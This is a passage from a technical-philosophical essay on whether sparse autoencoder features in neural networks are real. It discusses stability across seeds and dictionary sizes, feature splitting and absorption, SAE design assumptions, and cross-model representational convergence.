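But the plane takes up only 6% of that space and has ten features per dimension. In GPT-2, roughly 1,600 unstable features fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 dimensions, or just over three per dimension. The dictionary as a whole has 21 per dimension, yet most of its features reappear in most runs. Confinement to a smaller subspace therefore can't be the whole explanation of their instability.

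A realist could say instead that GPT-2 has many rare features and that each SAE has room for only some of them. If each run found a random 1,600 of $M$ equally rare features, a given feature from one run would reappear in another with probability $1600/M$. For this probability to be at most 5%, $M$ would have to be at least 32,000. A number that large is not absurd for features such as words beginning with "Tro" or "wr", which Gerasimov and colleagues list as unstable.

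Pooling more runs could help distinguish the two explanations. If $M$ were close to 32,000, the 96 runs would contain nearly all the rare features several times over, and new ones would have stopped appearing. If the directions are arbitrary, new ones should keep appearing, since a subspace of several hundred dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that don't match.

### Features that recur

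Even arbitrary directions could pass as stable across seeds if many of them lie in a subspace of few dimensions. Suppose the features are the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in a plane. However far one rotates the set, each direction stays within 45 degrees of one of the originals, so every feature has a match with a cosine of at least 0.707.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and tried to predict from a single run which features would recur in the other two. About 64% recurred in both at $k = 64$, but only about 3% did at $k = 256$, partly because most features were dead at that setting.

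Six statistics served as predictors of a feature's stability, including how often the feature is active, how strongly, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, frequency 61% of the time, and all six statistics together 87% of the time. A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it was right 77% of the time, after an adjustment for the different scale of the statistics.

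Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, that every run would have to find an isolated direction but that runs could find different directions in a crowded region. So they checked whether crowded features were matching by luck, as in the example of the four directions, by comparing when matched features were active. On the same text, the activation strengths of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The agreement was closest in the most crowded regions. If the runs had merely learned arbitrary directions in a shared subspace, the activations of a feature and its match would not be so closely correlated.

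Lim and colleagues present this as evidence against the shared-subspace explanation, and it is good evidence for stable features. But Gerasimov and colleagues proposed that explanation for unstable features. The test did not include those, because they have no match to compare, so the two results are compatible.

The stable features fit plain realism about individual features and the perspectival reading equally well. They recur as individuals, respond to the same tokens in different runs, carry most of what the SAE reconstructs, and largely disappear when the network's weights are random. A structuralist can accept these results, since a pattern of relations might be rigid enough to fix every position in it, but the structural reading gave no reason to expect them. Evidence that matched features have the same effects is still missing, and getting it requires ablations in both dictionaries.

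The right reading may therefore differ from feature to feature. At $k = 64$ on GPT-2, about half the features are stable and a tenth are unstable. The remaining 38% reappear, on average, in roughly 60% of runs. Calling SAE features as a class real or unreal ignores these differences.

### Why a seed is not a standpoint

The experiments illustrate why a perspectivist should not count each seed as a separate standpoint. Researchers can choose between $k = 80$ and $k = 32$ on GPT-2 because they can predict that the lower value will make more features recur and worsen the reconstruction. They have no reason to prefer seed 42 or seed 256, since they cannot predict anything about which features will appear when the seed changes.

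In Giere's comparison, someone who knows the rule behind a map projection can work out why Greenland looks so large and convert the map into another projection. A random seed provides no such rule, so knowing that a dictionary came from seed 42 doesn't help anyone interpret it.

Unexplained differences between seeds are therefore a problem for the perspectival reading, as they are for realism. The problem is less serious if these differences count as noise. On GPT-2, the unstable features are few and have little effect, so a perspectivist can reasonably call them noise. In Llama 3 8B, 70% of the features had no counterpart in the other run, and Paulo and Belrose did not measure how much those features contribute.

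The perspectivist's best response is to identify the standpoint with the settings and to count as true only what recurs across runs with those settings. The claim that layer 7 of GPT-2 has a certain feature relative to TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and 16,384 features would then be true if nearly every such SAE found that feature. This makes the view testable, but some standpoints would support far fewer true claims about features than others. Relative to Lim and colleagues' SAEs with $k = 256$, Pythia-70M would have hardly any features.

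### Methods that build in assumptions

The perspectival reading gains support if changing the method changes the features in ways predictable from the method's assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies the assumptions of several SAE designs from the shape of the region in activation space where a single feature can be active.

In a standard or JumpReLU SAE, a feature is active wherever a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose one concept corresponds to points near (1, 0) and another to points near (3, 0). A flat boundary between them can isolate the second concept. But a feature that is active on the first and not the second will also be active on everything further to the left, including any other concepts there.

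A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest scores. If we ignore offsets, tripling an activation triples every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) activate the same features. TopK SAEs therefore separate concepts by angle. They also use the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues designed another SAE, SpaDE, to avoid these restrictions. Each SpaDE feature has a prototype, a point in activation space, and is active only on inputs closer to its prototype than to most other prototypes. The number of active features can vary from input to input.

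| SAE type | Where a feature is active | Concepts that no flat boundary can separate | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | Wedges that widen from the centre | Partly | No |
| SpaDE | Around a prototype | Yes | Yes |

They tested these predictions first on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In one test, some clusters lay near the centre of a plane and others lay further out. The best features of the standard and JumpReLU SAEs identified an outer cluster with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did moderately on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a second test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs used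 more features for clusters with more dimensions.

Similar differences appeared in real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, parts of speech differed in dimension, and TopK needed different values of $k$ to capture them. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs had less specific features for some parts of speech, while SpaDE had features that identified them perfectly. SpaDE's features were again the most specific on DINOv2, an image model, and they scored perfectly for a few of the ten image classes, such as French horns.

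These differences fit the perspectival reading, because Hindupur and colleagues derived them from the designs before running the experiments. But a realist can also explain them. In the artificial data, the clusters are there whatever SAE one uses, and a design that mixes three of them into one feature is wrong. SpaDE's good results suggest that some SAEs are simply better than others, although Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it is best for all data, and note that it also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts. In the real networks, the experiments measured success against labels that people had chosen, such as parts of speech. None of the experiments tested the other half of the perspectival prediction, that a simple rule translates one design's features into another's.

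Comparisons between methods also have to account for variation between seeds. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) changed how a BatchTopK SAE (a TopK SAE that applies its cap to a batch of inputs instead of to each input) selects its active features. Many of the resulting features had no close counterpart in the original design, and the paper presents them as genuinely different structures in the activations. But the new versions' features also varied much more from seed to seed than BatchTopK's did, so some of the apparent difference between methods may be ordinary variation between runs.

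To separate the two effects, one could train many SAEs of each design and start from the features that are stable within one design. Suppose a feature recurs in 95% of TopK runs on a layer. If it recurs just as often in JumpReLU runs, that favours realism about the feature. If it is missing from nearly all of them, that favours the perspectival reading, provided that the designs' assumptions implied it would be missing, the JumpReLU features that replace it are also stable, and a simple rule connects the two sets.

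## Enlarging the dictionary

Researchers can enlarge a dictionary in steps and track what happens to a feature. In an early case, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters.

### Four ways to grow

Beyond a certain size, enlarging a dictionary might keep the same features and add only duplicates or features that never activate. This would favour realism about individual features, because neither the perspectival nor the structural reading gives a reason for growth to stop at one particular set of features.

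It might instead divide its features in an orderly tree, as when one feature for days of the week becomes seven. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines this formally. Let $\theta$ be the set of inputs on which the broad feature is active, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ the sets for the narrower ones. Then

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r}\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

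so the narrower features cover the same inputs between them and hardly overlap. An orderly tree fits the perspectival reading well, but it also fits realism if the branching comes to an end.

A larger dictionary might also recombine features. For example, it might replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square", a feature with two parents in the smaller dictionary. The two dictionaries would then give cross-cutting classifications, although both could span the same subspace and place the inputs in the same relations. This result would fit the structural reading best of the three. A realist would have to say that one of the dictionaries misrepresents the network.

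Lastly, a larger dictionary might keep dividing one continuous surface into smaller pieces, such as a ring into eight arcs and later into twenty-four. No division is more correct than another, so this would count against realism about individual features. It would favour the structural reading, or a realism that treats the surfaces themselves as the network's features.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

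In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique, complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 features to 98,304.

To compare two sizes, they rebuilt activations with features from both, which they call SAE stitching. Let $A$ be the features taken from the small dictionary, with strengths $f_i$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $B$ those taken from the large one, with strengths $g_j$ and directions $\mathbf{e}_j$. The stitched reconstruction is

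$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = w\,\mathbf{b}_A + (1-w)\,\mathbf{b}_B + \sum_{i \in A} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in B} g_j\,\mathbf{e}_j, \qquad w = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

where $\mathbf{b}_A$ and $\mathbf{b}_B$ are the two decoders' offsets, which turned out to be almost identical.

Suppose a researcher adds one feature from the large dictionary to the small one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature carries information that the small dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the stitched SAE represents the same thing twice, and they call it a reconstruction feature. Trying every combination would take too long, so they count a feature as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the small dictionary is below 0.7. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a threshold of 0.4 separated the two kinds better.

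They then turned a 768-feature dictionary into one with 12,288 features by adding the larger dictionary's novel features and replacing groups of the small dictionary's features with the larger dictionary's similar ones. Adding novel features lowered the error. The replacements reduced the number of features active at a time, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether they also lowered the error.

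Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where that feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than elsewhere and the larger SAE's was 13% higher. Random variation between runs can't account for most of the novel features, because 94% of features had a counterpart when the two dictionaries were the same size.

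Novel features show that small dictionaries are incomplete. A realist can accept this, since the true list may have many more than 768 features. The realist has more trouble explaining why some reconstruction features closely resembled more than one feature in the small dictionary, as they would if the large dictionary had recombined them.

### Six features or nine

Leask and colleagues explain recombination with Smith's example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and each input activates two of them. A larger dictionary has nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and each input activates only one.

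Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and every colour and shape appears at strength 1. If $\mathbf{b}$ is the direction for blue and $\mathbf{s}$ the direction for square, a blue square gives the activation $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}$. The larger dictionary's direction for a blue square must have length one, so the direction is $(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt2$ and its strength is $\sqrt2$.

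| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, but the nine-feature dictionary has a 29% lower sparsity penalty. An SAE that caps the number of active features also benefits, because it can use the freed slot to represent something else. For ten colours and ten shapes, a feature for each colour and each shape makes 20 features, while a feature for each combination makes 100, so recombination becomes feasible only as the dictionary grows.

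The result also depends on the data. If an input is strongly blue and only faintly square, say $\mathbf{b} + 0.2\,\mathbf{s}$, the closest a single "blue square" feature can get is $0.6\,\mathbf{b} + 0.6\,\mathbf{s}$, which leaves a squared error of 0.32. The six features rebuild the input exactly. This is why the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires features to occur at varied strengths.

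The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the 0.7 threshold. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.707 with each of its parents, just high enough to count as a reconstruction feature. A feature for a large blue square, with three perpendicular parents, has a cosine of 0.577 with each, so it would count as novel although it contains nothing new. The measured fall in error is therefore better evidence of novelty than the cosine.

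### Taking "Einstein" apart

If large dictionaries contain compounds, we should be able to break them up. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. It broke the direction of a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

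Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each part's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

This is good evidence that features in large dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they are merely compounds, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance among the directions. "German", "scientist" and "famous" describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, so whatever singles out Einstein must lie in the unexplained part of the direction or in the encoder's rule for when the feature is active. One could test this by removing only that part from the activation and checking whether the model still connects Einstein's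 name with relativity.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose whichever size suits the task.

### Features that survive enlargement

Peng and colleagues found features to be more stable across dictionary sizes. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on their two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. More common features were more likely to persist, as their theory predicts.

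For the Google model, they also trained second copies with new seeds, which allows a comparison between changing the seed and changing the size:

| Dictionary size | Matched in another seed of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

On the perspectival reading, changing the dictionary's size should lose many more features than changing the seed. It does at 512 features. At 32,768, nearly half the features have no match even in another dictionary of the same size, and few more lack one at the two larger sizes. Larger dictionaries offer more candidates for a match, so the right-hand column somewhat overstates how many features are preserved.

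A feature can also split while keeping its direction, because it may become active on fewer inputs. When Peng and colleagues compared activity instead of direction, the share of the 4,096 features that survived fell to 60% for the Google model and 66% for the other. Even these lower shares fit a growing fixed list much better than the GPT-2 results would suggest. The two studies differ in the kind of network, the SAE design and the range of sizes, so they don't directly contradict each other.

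If a network is small enough to limit how many features there are to find, the number found can stop growing as the dictionary gets larger. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three simple logical tasks and tested dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. The number of features levelled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising at every size tested when the penalty was weak.

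### Spending a dictionary on one surface

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when an SAE would spend most of its features on a few curved surfaces. In their model, the network represents many concepts, and concept $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of inputs. The SAE has $N$ features and assigns $n_i$ of them to concept $i$, which leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ on that concept. The best assignment minimises

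$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The model assumes that each feature serves a single concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs break these assumptions.

If every concept is a single direction, each needs only one feature, and a growing dictionary adds concepts in order from the most common to the rarest. If a concept is a surface instead, the dictionary can keep adding features for that same concept. In SAEs trained on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as more features divided the circle into smaller arcs.

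To find out how much this matters, they let frequency fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each concept fall as $L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. At the best assignment, one more feature must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes. This makes $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ the same for every concept, and so

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common surfaces take up a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes, and the number of concepts covered grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 1,000 times larger covers only about 126 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a surface, an SAE with 100 million features covered just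 3 million concepts.

Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on two unknown numbers. In public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a feature's frequency fell with its rank at a slope between −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own definition the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless range. The estimate is rough in any case, because tiling itself changes how often features are active.

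$\beta$ was about 0.05 for some hollow spheres. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which is probably more realistic, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of tiling. Features that cover neighbouring pieces of a surface should point in almost the same direction. In the Gemma SAEs, few features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. Features with very close neighbours were more common in an image model, but these could be duplicates.

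The researchers leave the question open. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs on Llama spread each surface over more features than necessary, but this doesn't settle the question either, since the number of features per surface might stop rising as the dictionary grows.

### Features with holes

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a partial form of splitting called feature absorption. A general feature, such as one for words that begin with E, stops activating on "elephant" because "elephant" has its own feature. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily", which had its own feature.

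The reason is the same as for the blue square. Every "elephant" begins with E, so an elephant feature whose direction includes the E direction can represent both the word and its first letter without a separate E feature being active. Absorption requires even less change to the dictionary than the blue square did, because it adds no features and only changes the direction of one and the activity of another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes the outcome as stable, with two overlapping features having become mutually exclusive. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), average absorption rates in one set of dictionaries reached about 0.35 and rose with size and sparsity.

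Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent this. The features have a fixed order, and the SAE must rebuild each activation several times, using a longer part of the list each time. Apart from a small term that revives inactive features, the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

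For Gemma-2-2B, the set $\mathcal{M}$ contained five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536. Suppose the general E feature is among the first 2,048 and the elephant feature comes later. If the E feature does not fire on "elephant", the first 2,048 features fail to reconstruct the E part of the activation, and the first term of the loss rises. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature intact.

With 40 features active on average, the nested design compared with a standard one as follows:

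| | Standard (BatchTopK) | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka features also shared fewer components. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance among their directions, against 55% for the standard design.

### Is splitting an artefact?

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such problems are "artifacts of myopic training objectives". The network was the same in both cases, so the holes in the standard SAE's features can't be due to the network alone. A realist could add that the general features were in the network all along and that the standard loss kept the SAE from learning them.

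The same argument applies to the Matryoshka SAE. Its loss rewards general features, so their presence in its dictionary may also be a product of the loss. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger sizes more weight, absorption became worse again. The nested SAE recovered the hierarchy built into their synthetic data, but that doesn't show what it would do without one. Training it on data with no hierarchy would show this. If it still produced general features, they would be poor evidence of anything in a real network.

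Evidence that doesn't depend on either loss is mixed. The standard in the absorption test is a classifier that reads the first letter from the activations, but the BERT example showed that a network may not use what a classifier can read. Bussmann and colleagues also tested the Matryoshka design on models that play chess and Othello, where the state of the board supplies known features, and found no clear advantage.

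Peng and colleagues provide a better argument for the realist, because they used an ordinary TopK loss with no nesting. *Tree SAE* (2026) repeats the common view that enlarging an SAE makes splitting worse. Peng and colleagues found that, for many letters, it gets worse and then better. For each of three dictionaries, the table gives the share of words on which the feature for an initial "a" was active:

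| Dictionary size | "ab…" | "ah…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered many of the cases that the general feature would otherwise have covered. In the largest, the general feature covered all its cases again, and the narrow features were also present. The drop in the general feature's coverage at the middle size disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. This kind of splitting therefore seems to come mainly from too tight a limit on active features.

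Nesting and a looser limit are quite different methods, and both restore general features for first letters. This makes it fairly likely that these features belong to the networks. However, Peng and colleagues have not yet tested language models' internal activations, and people chose the categories in both studies.

The conclusion doesn't extend to curved surfaces. In the benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues, a looser limit scattered surfaces further. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs that failed to represent surfaces compactly on Llama. The right limit may depend on whether the structure is a hierarchy or a surface.

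A perspectivist can take some comfort from how regularly the outcome depends on the settings. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates the point at which a dictionary should drop the narrow features and keep only their parent. Suppose $k$ narrow features are active together and each adds a part of length $r$ to the parent's direction. Using the parent alone saves $k-1$ active features, at a cost of $\lambda$ each, and leaves a squared error of $kr^2$. The parent alone is cheaper when

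$$\lambda > \frac{r^2 k}{k-1}$$

But this describes the best possible dictionary, and training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), 200 SAEs trained on synthetic nested features reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features, and none showed the merging of parent and child features that theory predicts.

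### Coarse and fine views

A perspectivist would naturally reply that small and large dictionaries are like maps of one country at two scales. The comparison works where features split in an orderly way. A feature missing from the small dictionary, such as "make sure", is like a village too small to appear on the coarser map.

Orderly splitting doesn't favour perspectivism over realism, however, because the small dictionary can be derived from the large one, but not the reverse. If one large dictionary contains both general and narrow features, as the largest SAE of Peng and colleagues does for letters, a single standpoint provides both views.

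Recombination would break the one-way relation, but it fits the map comparison less well. "Blue square" combines "blue" and "square", so it is not a more detailed version of "blue". Such cases occur in practice. When Bussmann and colleagues linked features across dictionary sizes, many of the resulting diagrams were not trees because some features had several parents. The researchers kept only the closest parent for display. Having several parents does not necessarily indicate distortion, since a feature for John Coltrane might properly belong under both jazz and saxophonists.

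A more serious problem appears when two objects are present at once. Let $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be the directions for red and circle. If the network simply adds its colour and shape directions, a blue square with a red circle gives

$$\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})+(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{c}) = (\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})+(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s})$$

The six-feature dictionary describes this activation in only one way, as blue, square, red and circle. The nine-feature dictionary has two equally sparse and accurate descriptions, and in one of them the square is red. The activation gives no basis for choosing between them. Yet the perspectival reading holds that the network determines whether a claim made from a given standpoint is true.

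If the network does represent which colour goes with which shape, its activations must contain something more than these four directions, and a "blue square" feature might be a real refinement. Researchers could test this by giving a model pairs of texts that differ only in which object has which colour. If the compound features switch when the colours do, the large dictionary shows detail that the small one misses. If they don't, the compounds are probably by-products of the sparsity penalty.

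## Comparing independently trained networks

Finding the same relations in two SAEs for the same layer is only weak evidence for the structural reading, because both SAEs reconstruct the same activations. Separately trained networks could arrange inputs differently, so a relation that recurs between them needs an explanation.

To answer Newman's objection, a structuralist must decide which relations to call real, and comparing networks also helps with this. The cautious version of the structural reading counts only relational structure as real, and the bolder version also counts metric geometry.

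Researchers compare two independently trained networks by giving both the same inputs and comparing the relations among the activations in each. They can't compare the activations entry by entry, because the fifth entry in one network doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other, and the lists of activations may differ in length.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They showed 78 vision models the same photographs, found each photograph's nearest neighbours in each model, and measured how much the sets of neighbours overlapped between models. Models that performed well on many tasks were more alike than models that performed poorly.

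Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions of those images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The researchers suggested three causes: few representations suit many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

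The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten per input. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

### Similarity that comes from size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can also score higher without being more alike. One cause is that their activations have more entries. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities among all pairs of inputs. For two unrelated sets of purely random activations, with $n$ inputs and $d$ entries per input, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 entries, that is 0.8. The effect is smaller on real activations because they are less random. Neighbour overlap has a chance level of only $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours,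 regardless of the number of entries. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. If each comparison independently had a 5% chance of producing a high score by luck, 20 comparisons would have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

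Gröger and colleagues corrected for both causes by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images. They recomputed every layer comparison, kept the best score, and repeated this many times. If $T$ is the best score on the real pairs and $c$ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right)$$

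They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a global arrangement.

### Separating relations from distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a measure for each combination:

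| | Which inputs are linked | How far apart the linked inputs are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, weighted by distance agreement |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by distance agreement |

Let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in network $X$. Neighbour overlap is

$$S_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

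The minimum spanning tree $T_X$ is the set of links that connects all the inputs, without loops, over the smallest total distance. It always has $n-1$ links, so the overlap of two trees is

$$S_{\text{tree}} = \frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

To bring in distances, You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight. They first divided all the distances in a network by their 90th percentile, so that the overall scale would not matter. If $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the resulting lengths of a link in the two networks, its weight is

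$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right) = \left(\frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

The weighted scores sum these weights instead of counting shared links. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the weight more for the same difference in length. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to 0.39, and at $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% difference has about the same effect.

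A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose two networks place four words at these positions along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network $X$ | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Network $Y$ | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 |

In both networks, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbour, as are "car" and "truck", so neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 4/4. Both spanning trees link "cat" to "dog", "dog" to "car" and "car" to "truck", so tree overlap is 3/3 and the networks are identical by both measures.

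The distances in the two networks are quite different. "Cat" and "dog" are 1 apart in $X$ and 4 apart in $Y$, "dog" and "car" are 7 and 5 apart, and "car" and "truck" are 2 and 1 apart. The 90th percentile is the same in both networks, so rescaling changes nothing. At $\tau = 1$, the three links have weights of 0.25, 0.71 and 0.50, the weighted neighbour score is 0.375, and the weighted tree score is 0.49. At $\tau = 0.1$, the scores fall to 0.0005 and 0.012.

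### What recurs between images and text

You and colleagues applied all four measures, with calibration, to 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models drawn from 12 language models and 17 vision models. Without weights, every pair scored above chance on both neighbour overlap and tree overlap, and larger models generally scored higher. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers required closer agreement about distances. The last two columns give the average rank correlation between model size and neighbour score within families of similar models.

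| Distance agreement | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Trend with language model size | Trend with vision model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| $\tau = 0.001$ | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| $\tau = 0.0001$ | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

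The weaker trends with size are better evidence than the lower scores that distances converge less than relations do. A smaller $\tau$ always lowers the scores, because it reduces the weight of every link whose lengths differ at all, but it need not weaken the trends, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. The trends for the tree scores also weakened, from 0.77 to 0.13 for language models and from 0.89 to −0.17 for vision models. You and colleagues found similar results when they used cosines instead of distances, when they estimated distances along the curved surface on which the activations lie, and when they compared 143 pairs of video and language models.

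This supports the cautious structuralist over the bolder one, with some reservations. For vision models, the trend in the neighbour score hardly weakened at $\tau = 0.1$, so agreement to within roughly 10% may still improve with size. Agreement to within 1% is a strict standard for any two networks. The calibration also doesn't measure how closely the lengths of shared links would agree by chance, because shuffling the captions destroys most of those links.

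Tree overlap is limited evidence for global structure because it partly measures neighbour overlap. Unless distances are tied, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. In the four-word example, only the link from "dog" to "car" adds global information. A better test would count only links between inputs that are not near neighbours.

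The relations shared between images and text are also coarse, mostly a division into broad categories. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and in so small a collection an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues searched up to 15 million captioned images in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues had found.

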